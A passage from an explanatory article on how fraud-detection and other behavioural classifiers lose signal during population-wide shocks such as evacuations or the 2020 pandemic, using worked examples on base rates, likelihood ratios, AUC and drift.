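# Behavioural classifiers in a crisis: detecting lost signal and falling back safely

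## What behavioural classifiers assume about ordinary life

A behavioural classifier scores people, accounts or places by their recorded behaviour to pick out a rare target group. Banks use these systems to find stolen cards, online shops use them to find fake accounts, and police forces and armies use them to find threats. Anything outside the target group is an ordinary case, even if its behaviour is unusual.

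A bank cannot observe theft directly in a payment log, so it looks for behaviour that tends to accompany theft, such as a payment from a phone the customer has never used before. A measured behaviour used as a sign of something that cannot be observed is called a proxy feature. It is useful only while ordinary people seldom show it. A population-wide shock is an event, such as a war, a pandemic or a bank run, that changes the behaviour of a large part of the population at about the same time. Within days, it can lead ordinary customers to behave in ways that used to distinguish thieves, while the classifier keeps producing scores that look the same as before.

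Card fraud makes a good worked example, because banks, shops and regulators have published a fair amount about how the parts fit together.

### From a payment to a decision

A bank's raw record of a card payment contains little information. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a tutorial with simulated card data, starts from little more than a time, an amount, a customer number, a number for the merchant's terminal and a fraud label. The customer and terminal numbers are almost useless to a learning algorithm because they are only identifiers, and terminal 3548 is not "larger" than terminal 1983. The tutorial's code therefore adds flags for night and weekend payments, and calculates each customer's number of payments and average spend over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. For each terminal, it computes the recent share of fraudulent payments, with the window moved back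 a week because victims and investigators need time to discover a fraud.

Ilse pays by card about twice a day, and her last 60 payments averaged €36. At 01:40 on a Wednesday, someone uses her card number to buy a €420 laptop online, from a device the bank has no record of. She had made two payments in the preceding 24 hours, of €12 and €30. The tutorial's windows include the current payment, so her one-day average rises to €154, while her 30-day average rises only to about €42. The longer window serves as a baseline, the record of past behaviour that the bank compares new behaviour against.

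A model combines these features into a score, say 91 out of 100, and the bank flags every payment that scores above its threshold of 80. Writing from inside Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* how a decision system combines the score with rules that investigators have written, then lets the request through, asks for more verification, blocks it, or hands it to a person. Ilse's bank sends a request for confirmation to her app, because the features are identical whether her old laptop died the night before a deadline or a thief has her card number.

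All this usually has to happen within 20 to 1,000 milliseconds, according to Mao, Liu and colleagues in the 2018 Microsoft paper *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*. They note that if the system takes too long, the purchase generally goes through. This is a crude form of fallback, the reduced way of working that a system adopts when its scores can't be trusted or, as here, don't arrive.

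Confirmation of whether a payment was fraudulent arrives much more slowly. Mao and colleagues distinguish a manual reviewer's verdict, which takes minutes to hours, from a chargeback, the cardholder's formal dispute, which can take weeks or months to reach the merchant. An automatic rejection gives an instant but uncertain answer because, as Tax and colleagues point out, nobody sees whether a victim would have complained if the payment had gone through. Their remedy is a control group of payments that the firm always approves, although this lets some fraud through. More generally, an audit sample is a random selection of cases that staff investigate to learn their true status, whatever action the system would take.

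### Four measures and one small count

Fraud is so rare that intuition about it is unreliable. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counts about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that belong to the target group, was therefore 0.015%. It was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments in person.

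Suppose a bank processes 100,000 remote payments in a day and 68 of them are fraudulent. The classifier's performance figures in this table are invented.

| | Fraudulent | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 500 | 551 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 99,432 | 99,449 |
| All | 68 | 99,932 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of the target group that the system flags, here 51 out of 68, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that it flags, here 500 out of 99,932, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target group, here 51 out of 551, or about 9%. So even though the system doesn't flag 99.5% of ordinary payments, it still inconveniences roughly ten honest customers for each fraud it catches. With the same detection and false positive rates but the base rate for in-person payments, it would raise some 500 flags, of which about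 2 would be correct.

Nearly all the flags come from the ordinary group because it is so large. What the fraud team sees on a given day therefore depends much more on how honest people behave than on how thieves do.

### Whose past, and what kind of model

A classifier can judge whether behaviour is unusual by comparing it with a personal baseline, which is Ilse's own record, or a population baseline, which is what customers in general do. In a feature-selection study on card fraud, Jurgovsky found that summaries of a user's own payment history were more useful than summaries of a merchant's, which is a point in favour of personal baselines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows a payment provider to skip the extra proof of identity for a remote payment it judges low-risk, within limits on amount and fraud rate. To do so, the provider must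 use both baselines, combining the individual's past spending with the payment histories of its users into one risk score, and must find no abnormal spending pattern, unusual device or abnormal location.

Suppose the river rises and the authorities tell half of Ghent to leave overnight. Ilse buys a train ticket at two in the morning, in a town she has never visited, on her sister's phone. This is very unusual against her personal baseline, and thousands of her neighbours are also departing from theirs. Her 30-day average will include activity from before the evacuation for a month. When she goes home, her normal shopping will stand out because the average will then reflect the evacuation.

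How a population baseline performs depends on how often the bank recalculates it. If the figures date from last spring, the whole city looks abnormal. If the bank refreshes them every hour, the crowd's behaviour shifts the baseline and Ilse's ticket soon looks unremarkable, but so does a ticket that a thief buys with her card.

The other choice is what the model learns from. A supervised model trains on past payments labelled for fraud and learns which combinations of features went with it. An anomaly detector needs no labels and looks only for behaviour that is far from the rest. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025), for example, computes four features per card using only card, merchant, amount and time, plots them in pairs, and leaves an analyst to circle the outlying cards. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) combines three automatic detectors with signals such as spending sprees,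 and its framework marks about 1–2% of transactions as anomalous. If a detector flagged 1% of the 100,000 payments in the table and caught all 68 frauds, 93% of its flags would still be false.

Tax and colleagues report that supervised models often do better in industrial use, especially at recognising attacks that were already under way when the model was trained, while anomaly detectors can pick up attacks nobody has labelled yet. A shock probably hurts the anomaly detector more. It identifies fraud only by how unusual behaviour is, so it flags honest people when they start behaving unusually. Tax and colleagues expect a spike of false positives even from a routine redesign of the shop's website. A supervised model goes wrong only where it relies on features that ordinary people have started to show. Those are often its best features, because the model gives weight to features that were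 rare among honest customers.

### The assumption underneath

All of these designs assume that most people will keep behaving roughly as they did before. In *The Silent Problem*, a paper on failing models in health care, Bennett, Balusu and colleagues (2022) write that machine learning depends on the basic principle that what happened in the past is likely to repeat. The same assumption appears in payments law, where the European Commission's regulation requires providers to base their monitoring on elements "typical of the payment service user" in normal use of the user's security credentials.

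Its successor, the EU's coming Payment Services Regulation, sets a slightly stricter standard for suspicion. According to a summary of the draft by the financial-software firm Finologee, the rules on when the recipient's bank may withhold money provide that an unusual payment order does not automatically amount to suspected fraud. The regulation is not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December 2026, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

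Behavioural classifiers also rely on departures from habit being rare and mostly independent of one another, an assumption that is seldom written down. People do break their habits all the time, such as when they move house, fall ill or buy a laptop at night. But they do it at different times and for unrelated reasons, so the total number of departures hardly changes.

If each of the 99,932 ordinary payments in the table independently has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, the expected number of false flags is 500, with a standard deviation of √(99,932 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 22. A review team that can handle 650 flags a day will almost never be overrun. But if the false flags share a cause, they may be correlated. When *n* payments have the same chance of a false flag and any two of those flags have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Even a ρ of 0.001, too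 small to notice by comparing pairs of customers, raises the standard deviation tenfold to about 224, which makes days with 650 flags common.

Real shocks are more clustered than this formula suggests, with long quiet stretches and then one terrible week. The false positive rate averaged over several years can look fine despite that week. A test on quiet months measures the rate but provides almost no information about the correlation.

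Independence also matters within a single case. Suppose 5% of ordinary payments happen at night, 5% come from a new device and 5% come from an unfamiliar town. If the three were unrelated, one ordinary payment in 8,000 would show them all, and the combination would be strong evidence of theft. Ilse's payment on the night train shows all three for one reason. A model trained on past payments learns how often these features coincided in those payments, but not how often they coincide in an evacuation that the data do not contain.

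### Three sources of drift

Drift is any change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the target group. Mao and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let *X* stand for a payment's features and *Y* for its status, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Drift occurs when the joint distribution of the two moves by more than some chosen amount δ between one time and the next:

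‖p<sub>t+1</sub>(X, Y) − p<sub>t</sub>(X, Y)‖ > δ

Because p(X, Y) = p(X|Y) p(Y), the movement must come from the share of fraud, p(Y), or from the behaviour of one of the two groups, p(X|Y), or both. The model's job is to estimate the chance that a payment with features *x* is fraudulent, which by Bayes' rule is

p(Y=1|x) = p(x|Y=1) p(Y=1) / [p(x|Y=1) p(Y=1) + p(x|Y=0) p(Y=0)]

A shock raises p(x|Y=0), the frequency of suspicious-looking behaviour among honest people. This increases the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the true probability that someone showing this behaviour is committing fraud falls, even though fraudsters behave as before. Whether a higher threshold would help depends on whether ordinary and target scores have risen equally (a shift in level) or moved closer together (a loss of separation).

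Tax and colleagues trace drift in fraud detection to three sources. The first is fraudsters, who modify blocked attacks until something works, do more of what succeeds, and occasionally retry an old trick to see whether the system still catches it. This drift is mostly gradual and never really stops. The second is genuine users, whose behaviour changes with the seasons, a new version of the website or an exceptional event. The third is upstream models, the automatic checks that a customer passes earlier on. If a shop improves its fraud check at login, a different mix of fraudsters reaches the check at payment, and the payment model's data shift even though nobody outside the company has done anything new.

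The right response depends on the source of the change. A new attack should be caught and a new customer habit let through, while an upstream change may only require talking to the team that made it. Tax and colleagues list separating attacks from platform changes as an open research problem. This is harder in a crisis because customers can flee, thieves can imitate them, and a nervous login team can tighten its rules, all in the same week.

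### Why a shock is different from slow drift

The obvious difference between a crisis and ordinary drift is speed. Bennett and colleagues write that the pandemic changed behaviour almost overnight, whereas drift is usually less abrupt and less obvious. Speed matters because labels arrive slowly. Tax and colleagues note that online businesses can retrain their models daily, but the training data for a model retrained today includes few confirmed frauds from the past fortnight. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), researchers studying card fraud mostly diagnose drift passively, when the error rate goes up. If chargebacks take two months, a three-week panic will end before anyone can measure the errors it caused.

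When all customers change their behaviour at once, there is no comparison group left to show what normal looks like. Under slow drift, only a few customers change each week, and the rest still provide that comparison. A simultaneous change also sends many false flags to the same few investigators at once, and Mao and colleagues warn that review quality suffers when reviewers are flooded.

Past data is also of little help in a crisis. A bank can use labelled data from last December to see how Christmas shopping distorts spending, but it has no labelled examples for the first evacuation of a city. An earlier crisis of another kind may have changed quite different features.

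A shock is easier to notice than slow drift. Drift can degrade a model for months before anyone suspects it, whereas a bank learns of a flood or an invasion from the news, weeks before the first chargebacks arrive.

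## Calculating how much signal a crisis removes

How useful a bank's fraud scores remain in a crisis depends on how strongly each behaviour indicated fraud beforehand and how many honest people have since adopted it. A bank can infer from news of a crisis that its customers are behaving differently, but not how useful the scores still are.

### The likelihood ratio

The signal in a piece of behaviour *x* is its likelihood ratio, which is how common *x* is in the target group divided by how common it is among ordinary cases:

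LR(x) = p(x | target) / p(x | ordinary)

Suppose that in a normal week 10% of fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of ordinary ones show a login from a new device. The likelihood ratio of a new device is then 20. Bayes' rule is simpler in odds than in probabilities:

odds of fraud after seeing x = LR(x) × odds of fraud before seeing x

If one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, the odds start at 1 to 999. A new device raises them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

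During an evacuation, people log in on whatever phone is at hand. If 5% of ordinary accounts show a new device that week, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 0.2%. If 10% do, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at the base rate of 1 to 999. In medicine, *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* describes a test with this ratio as uninformative. If 20% of ordinary accounts show a new device, the ratio is 0.5 and a new device is mild evidence of honesty. The classifier still scores a new device as if the ratio were 20, as it was in the training data.

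Mao and colleagues track the natural logarithm of this ratio, which credit-risk modellers call the weight of evidence. It is convenient because the weights of independent features add up. A ratio of 20 has a weight of 3.0, a ratio of 2 has a weight of 0.7, and a ratio of 1 has a weight of 0. They recalculate it daily over the past four and eight weeks. Averaging over these periods smooths out noise but delays the response to a shock. One week into an evacuation in which 10% of ordinary accounts show a new device, the four-week average would be about 2.9%, and the bank would still calculate a ratio of 3.5 when the true ratio is 1.

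A flag has a likelihood ratio too, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives precision from it, with π as the base rate:

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × 1/LR)

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 111 to be right one time in ten and 999 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that the tools US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial have ratios between about 2 and 6.

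### A million accounts in normal times

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Ordinary accounts have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and fraudulent accounts have scores that follow N(3,1). These figures are invented, but they make each later step easy to check.

The bank flags accounts that score above 2.5. This threshold catches 691 fraudulent accounts (69.1% of them) and produces about 6,200 false alerts (about 0.62% of ordinary accounts). Precision is 10%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 111.

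Changing the threshold would change all these figures, so it helps to have a measure of separation that does not depend on it. The usual one is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a proof that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen target case outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one. With normal curves, the difference between two such scores is also normal. Its mean is the gap between the groups and its variance is the sum of their variances, so

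AUC = Φ((μ<sub>target</sub> − μ<sub>ordinary</sub>) / √(σ²<sub>target</sub> + σ²<sub>ordinary</sub>)) = Φ(3/√2) = 0.98

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and a coin toss gives 0.5.

A system can have an AUC of 0.98 even though nine out of ten of its alerts are wrong. This happens because fraud is rare, as with the card payments earlier, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that the AUC can be misleading in such cases. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, had already argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects rare computer break-ins. The AUC is useful for judging how well the system separates the two groups, but only precision gives the share of alerts that are correct.

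### Case A: every score rises

In case A, the crisis adds 2 to every score, for thieves and honest customers alike. A curfew might do this by pushing all online shopping, including shopping with stolen cards, into the same few hours of the night.

Ordinary scores now follow N(2,1) and fraud scores N(5,1). With the threshold still at 2.5, false alerts rise to about 308,000. The bank catches 994 frauds instead of 691, but precision drops to 0.3%, and no review team could work through the queue. Raising the threshold by 2 as well, to 4.5, restores the original results of 6,200 false alerts, 691 frauds caught and 10% precision. The AUC stays at 0.98 throughout because this is a shift in level, which moves both groups' scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

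Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. This general rule underlies the repair, so subtracting 2 from every score would work as well as raising the threshold. It also means that no such rescaling can improve a score that ranks people badly.

Something similar happens in medicine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients about as well as they had at the start, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury.

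The repair works only if the scale extends high enough. If the software caps scores at 4, about 22,700 ordinary accounts in case A tie with 841 fraudulent ones at the maximum. No threshold can separate them, so the bank has to flag all of them or none.

### Case B: only ordinary scores rise

In case B, honest customers' scores rise by 2 and thieves' scores stay the same, so ordinary scores follow N(2,1) and fraud scores follow N(3,1). At the old threshold, the bank again gets about 308,000 false alerts. It still catches 691 frauds, and precision is 0.2%.

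This time, a threshold of 4.5 brings false alerts back down to 6,200 but catches only about 67 frauds. Catching 691 would still mean accepting the 308,000 false alerts. This is a loss of separation, as the gap between the groups has shrunk from 3 to 1 and the AUC has fallen to Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.

In normal times, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e<sup>3x − 4.5</sup>, so a score of 4 has a ratio of about 1,800. In case A, a score of 6 has that ratio, and 16% of fraudulent accounts still score higher. In case B, the ratio becomes e<sup>x − 2.5</sup>, so a score would have to be 10 to have a ratio of about 1,800. That is seven standard deviations above the average fraudulent account, so in practice no account reaches it. Case B reduces the average weight of evidence across fraudulent accounts from 4.5 to 0.5, a loss of eight-ninths.

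The AUC makes the damage look milder because it gives weight to every threshold, including ones that would flag half the bank's customers. At thresholds that flag few enough customers for the review team to handle, the bank misses nine-tenths of the frauds it used to catch.

Two new habits, each as strong a sign of fraud as a new device, are enough to move an honest customer this far. Before the crisis, each extra point of score multiplies the odds of fraud by e³, or about 20. A new device also has a likelihood ratio of about 20, so each habit raises the score by about 1, and the two together raise it by about 2.

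Pollanen works through a similar collapse between two groups of people instead of two periods, using an imaginary tool that counts ten risk markers of the kind that police and courts record. Among people who will not commit a violent offence, each marker appears in 15% of a lightly policed group and 35% of a heavily policed one. Among future offenders, the markers are equally common in both groups. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, and the likelihood ratio drops from 56.7 to 4.2. At a base rate of 3%, precision falls from 64% to 11%. The markers are a little over twice as common among non-offenders in the second group, but false positives are thirteen times as common, because counting markers that occur together magnifies any rise in how common each one is.

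Case B is probably the more natural result of a civilian crisis, at least for the strongest proxy features. Thieves who already work at night from unfamiliar devices can increase that behaviour only slightly, whereas honest customers can increase it a great deal.

### Case C: the crisis reaches a fifth of accounts

Few crises affect everyone. In case C, both groups move up by 2, but only in the affected region, which contains a fifth of accounts. The gap between the two groups stays the same both inside and outside the region.

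With a single threshold of 2.5, the bank catches 752 frauds but gets about 66,600 false alerts, 61,600 of them on the fifth of customers in the affected region. Precision is 1.1%. To bring false alerts back down to 6,200, the bank has to raise that threshold to about 3.87, and it then catches only 328 frauds. It finds 87% of the fraud in the region and 19% elsewhere, and more than 99% of the false alerts still fall on people in the region. Using a threshold of 4.5 inside the region and 2.5 outside it fully restores the bank's earlier performance.

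Pooling the two populations makes the model look worse than it is. To calculate the pooled AUC, pick a random fraudulent account and a random ordinary one:

- In 68% of such pairs, both accounts come from the same side of the regional boundary, and the fraudulent one wins with probability 0.983.
- In 16%, the fraudulent account is inside the region and the ordinary one outside, and the fraudulent one almost always wins.
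- In the other 16%, it is the other way round, and the fraudulent account wins with probability 0.76.

The weighted average is 0.95. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formula and shows that pooling can also make a model look better than it is. Their system for finding breast cancer had an AUC of 0.838 on American scans and 0.892 on British ones, but 0.945 on both sets combined. It gave British scans higher scores whether or not there was cancer, and the British set contained far more cancers. In case C, if 90% of the fraud were in the affected region, the pooled AUC would rise to 0.99 even though the model had not improved for anyone.

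Separate thresholds only work if the bank knows which accounts are affected. An ordinary account in the affected region has a 31% chance of being falsely flagged if the bank applies the threshold meant for everyone else. Missing one affected account in ten would roughly double the total number of false alerts.

### Case D: no separation left

Case D extends case B. Ordinary scores rise by 3, so both groups follow N(3,1) and the AUC is 0.5. Three habits, each with a ratio of 20, would be about enough to cause this rise. Examples are using a borrowed phone, buying at night and being in an unfamiliar town.

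At the old threshold, the bank flags 69% of thieves and 69% of everyone else. Precision is 0.1%, the same as the base rate. As Sameni points out, the detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold when the two curves coincide. A stricter threshold therefore reduces the number of alerts without improving precision, and picking the same number of accounts at random would work equally well.

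| Situation | Threshold | False alerts | Frauds caught | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 2.5 | 6,200 | 691 | 10% | 0.98 |
| A: all scores up by 2 | 2.5 | 308,200 | 994 | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| A, after raising the threshold | 4.5 | 6,200 | 691 | 10% | 0.98 |
| B: ordinary scores up by 2 | 2.5 | 308,200 | 691 | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| B, after raising the threshold | 4.5 | 6,200 | 67 | 1.1% | 0.76 |
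| C: a fifth of all scores up by 2 | 2.5 | 66,600 | 752 | 1.1% | 0.95 |
| C, with separate thresholds | 2.5 and 4.5 | 6,200 | 691 | 10% | 0.98 in each part |
| D: ordinary scores up by 3 | 2.5 | 690,800 | 691 | 0.1% | 0.50 |

### Why alert counts cannot tell A from B

On the first morning of the crisis, the bank sees only the total number of alerts, which is about 309,200 in case A and about 308,900 in case B. The difference of 300 is smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation, whose standard deviation would be about 460 even if all customers behaved independently. If ordinary scores in case B had risen by 2.001 instead of 2, the difference would vanish. The thieves hardly affect the total because there are 999 ordinary accounts for every fraudulent one.

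The alert count is even more misleading after the bank raises its threshold. In case A, alerts return to about 6,900, the normal figure. In case B, they settle at about 6,300. Someone watching the queue would conclude in both cases that the adjustment had worked, although in case B the bank is missing 933 frauds out of 1,000.

Looking at the whole distribution of scores helps only a little to tell case A from case B. If both curves were perfectly normal, about 1,850 accounts would score above 5 in case A and about 1,370 in case B, a visible difference. But if the spread of ordinary scores in case B had grown by just 3%, about 1,850 accounts would score above 5 there too, and nobody knows the spread of honest behaviour in a new crisis to within 3%.

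A different situation can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as case A. Suppose the 1,000 accounts with scores around 5 belong to volunteers buying emergency supplies in one town after another, while the 1,000 thieves score around 2, like most accounts. A threshold of 4.5 now catches about 6 frauds instead of 691. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers that return several possible labels for each case. They show that old labelled data and unlimited new unlabelled data can fit two situations that need different thresholds. More unlabelled data does not help, because it does not show which cases belong to which group.

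An extra assumption can make up for missing labels, but a crisis tends to break the convenient assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes methods that estimate a model's performance without new labels. They commonly assume that the mix of features has changed but the chance of fraud for a given set of features has not. One method gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new data. Applied to the scores in case B, it would predict about 59,000 frauds among the 309,000 alerts and a precision of 19%, nearly twice the figure for normal times. The true figures are 691 frauds and 0.2%. The method counts honest evacuees as thieves because people with such scores often were thieves before the crisis. The bank has to investigate a sample of accounts to find out which case it is in.

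### If fraud becomes more common too

Criminals often take advantage of a crisis, so the base rate of fraud may rise while the scores are failing. A higher base rate changes precision but not the AUC, which depends on how fraudulent accounts score relative to ordinary ones, not on how many there are of each. If fraud tripled in normal times, with nothing else changed, precision at the old threshold would rise from 10% to 25%.

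*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) draws the same distinction for medical models. When a model infers a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis, a change in how common the condition is can make its probabilities wrong without harming its ability to rank patients. Fraud detection mostly works this way too, since the theft leads to the strange login. But the argument only covers a change in the amount of fraud, and a crisis also changes what honest people do.

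When both happen together, one can hide the other. Suppose ordinary scores rise by 2, as in case B, fraud becomes ten times as common, and the bank raises its threshold to 4.5. It then gets about 6,800 alerts, of which 668 are correct (9.8% precision), compared with 6,900 alerts and 691 correct (10%) before the crisis. The review team sees little change, but the detection rate has fallen from 69% to 7%, and more than 9,300 fraudulent accounts go unflagged. Good precision during a crisis is therefore weak evidence that a classifier still works, and the bank also needs to estimate how much fraud it is missing.

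### Where the normal curve misleads

The four cases shift every score in a group by the same amount, but a real crisis affects people differently. Some flee, others stay at home, and a few drive back and forth across the country delivering supplies. Ordinary scores may spread out even if their average barely changes. If their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5 around the same mean, false alerts at a threshold of 2.5 rise from 6,200 to about 47,700. Raising the threshold to 3.75 brings false alerts back to 6,200 but catches only 227 frauds. The AUC is 0.95, the same as in case C, where separate thresholds recovered the whole loss, so a modest fall in AUC does not show how much of the loss the bank can repair.

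Unequal spreads also mean that a higher score is not always more suspicious. In this example, the likelihood ratio rises until a score of about 5.4 and then falls, because honest people in extreme situations account for a growing share of the highest scores.

Normal curves are least reliable in their tails, which is where the threshold is. A classifier that counts coincidences can react to a shock much more sharply than the four cases suggest. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system flags about 226. If a crisis doubled the chance of each match to 1%, the same calculation gives about 83,500.

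That calculation treats the attributes as independent. Pollanen notes that correlated attributes carry less information than the same number of independent ones, and roughly estimates that a year of daily observations is worth only about six independent observations if habits persist for about a month. He also warns that disasters and mass gatherings would raise false alerts above his figures, which is right when the event makes each match more likely, as an evacuation does.

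Ilse's night train produced several suspicious features from a single cause, and we can measure the harm this does with likelihood ratios. In the earlier example, 10% of fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of ordinary ones show a new device in a normal week. If an unfamiliar town has the same figures, and the two features are independent within each group, about 10 fraudulent accounts and 25 ordinary ones show both. The likelihood ratio of the pair is 20 × 20, or 400, and more than a quarter of the accounts with both features are fraudulent.

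If an evacuation raises the share of ordinary accounts with each feature to 5%, each feature still has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If the features were still independent, the pair would have a ratio of 4 and would remain useful. But the same evacuees have new devices and are in unfamiliar towns, so about 50,000 ordinary accounts now show both features, while the number of fraudulent accounts with both is still 10. The pair's ratio is therefore 0.2. An account with both features is now less likely to be fraudulent than one picked at random, but a classifier trained before the evacuation still multiplies the account's odds of fraud by 400.

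## Which features fail in payments, banking and markets

A bank can work out in advance which of its features a crisis would make unreliable. For each feature, it writes down the habit that keeps the flagged behaviour rare among honest customers, then looks for events that would make many of them break that habit at once. Scott Zoldi is chief analytics officer at FICO, whose software scores card payments for about 9,000 financial institutions. He gave the payments magazine Digital Transactions the usual reason for distrusting a new device: "Humans are creatures of habit". The card network Visa makes the same assumption in *A smarter future for fraud prevention*, which describes customers' habits as generally more stable than fraud.

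### Listing the exposed features

A shock changes a feature's likelihood ratio by a simple rule:

new ratio = old ratio × (growth in frequency among the target group) / (growth in frequency among ordinary cases)

If both groups show the behaviour twice as often, the ratio stays the same. But neither frequency can rise above 100%. In the earlier example, 10% of fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of ordinary ones show a new device, so the fraudulent share can grow at most tenfold, while the ordinary share can grow up to 200-fold. The ratio can therefore fall furthest for features that are rarest among ordinary accounts.

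The list needs a column for the target group because that group's behaviour determines the numerator of the fraction. The entries below are judgements for a card issuer, and a fraud team should check them against its own records.

| Feature | Habit it relies on | Shock that would break it | Would thieves change too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New merchant | People return to the same shops | Shortages, shop closures, a move to online shopping | Little, as they already use shops that are new to the victim |
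| New or dormant account | Few people open or revive an account on any one day | A lockdown, a bank run | Yes, they can open more accounts while staff are busy |
| Time of day | People sleep and work at regular hours | A curfew, an evacuation, home working | Yes, they can easily shop when everyone else does |
| Device | People keep the same phone for years | An evacuation, long power cuts | Little, as many already use a device the bank does not know |
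| Location | People live and shop in a few places | An evacuation, a border closure that strands travellers | Little, unless they can fake a location near the victim |
| Basket | People buy similar things in similar amounts | Stockpiling, home working | Yes, if scarce goods are easy to resell |
| Spending speed | People spread their purchases over the week | Stockpiling, a bank run | Little, as they already hurry before the bank blocks the card |

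The list is most useful when the bank checks it separately for each type of shock. An evacuation disrupts the habits behind device, location, time of day and merchant for the same customers, so a model that relies mainly on those four features loses almost all its signal. A lockdown leaves device and location mostly intact, because people are at home using their own phones.

Some features become better at detecting fraud during a crisis. Suppose 20% of fraudulent payments and 4% of ordinary ones come from an unfamiliar town, a ratio of 5. If a lockdown cuts the ordinary figure to 1% and fraudsters carry on as before, the ratio rises to 20. It falls again when the lockdown ends and people resume travelling. A bank that had retrained its model on the higher ratio would then flag too many genuine payments by holidaymakers.

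### Baskets, shops and accounts in 2020

The pandemic is the best-documented test of such a list. Shopping baskets changed fastest. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Will Douglas Heaven, MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that Covid-related products took over Amazon's top ten searches in several countries within a week at the end of February. Searches peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. A bank with customers in all these countries would have faced something like case C, in which only part of the population has changed and a single threshold works badly everywhere.

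Sources disagree about the merchant feature. American Express's own fraud model consists of more than 1,000 decision trees, which check things such as whether the cardholder has visited a shop in the past six months. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* reports that spending patterns changed overnight and set off new fraud alerts. People went from one unfamiliar supermarket to another looking for supplies, bought online what they used to buy in person, and spent large sums at once. These changes simultaneously disrupted the habits that the merchant, basket and spending-speed features rely on.

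Two firms that sell fraud detection saw much less disruption. David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, told Heaven that spending had become "a contraction of their old habits". People kept using Amazon and Netflix but stopped buying expensive items or trying new places, both of which raise suspicion. In FF News' *Cracking or coping?*, Andy Renshaw of Feedzai likewise says performance was stable because customers were still using familiar merchants. He also mentions people starting to buy from their supermarkets online.

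The accounts may all be accurate. American Express described the rush for supplies in March, and Excell spoke some weeks later, when many people had settled into a smaller routine. A bank's total alert count could also stay steady while the mix changed, if new supermarket alerts replaced those that foreign holidays used to cause. But Excell and Renshaw have a commercial interest in reporting that their products kept working, and neither gives an error rate.

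Online shops had a harder time with new accounts. Mark Strachan works for Cybersource, a Visa company that sells fraud screening to merchants. He told The Paypers, a payments news site, that a new customer account or the use of a dormant one was "now just as likely to indicate legitimate orders". If he meant that the feature had become equally common in honest and fraudulent orders, its likelihood ratio had fallen to 1. He said some merchants were struggling with many false positives, but gave no figures. He recommended the kind of combined human and automated service his firm provides.

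A shop is more exposed to this problem than a bank because it has less of each customer's history. When Ilse first orders groceries online, the supermarket has only a new account to go on, but her bank can see from years of weekly grocery payments that only the way she pays has changed.

### The move online

That change in how people pay was enough by itself to raise fraud scores. According to Reuters' *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (2022), FICO's models had learned that fraud is more common in online payments, so they treated the surge in online shopping as a surge in fraud.

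European payment figures for 2024 illustrate the size of this effect. The fraud rates for remote payments and for all card payments imply that remote payments made up about 19% of payments and 84% of frauds, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. If honest customers had doubled their remote share to 38% and thieves had not changed their behaviour, the ratio would have halved to 2.2. Even if thieves had moved entirely online, it would have recovered only to about 2.6.

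FICO's observations suggest that honest customers' behaviour changed more than thieves' in at least one market. *Is COVID-19 Leading to More Food Delivery Fraud?* reports that food delivery fraud rose proportionately less than the use of food delivery, so an order was weaker evidence of fraud than before. *COVID-19 Checklist for Banks* also notes that airlines, hotels and entertainment no longer posed the same level of risk. Both sources are a vendor's observations, and neither gives error rates for the models affected.

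### What the firms changed by hand

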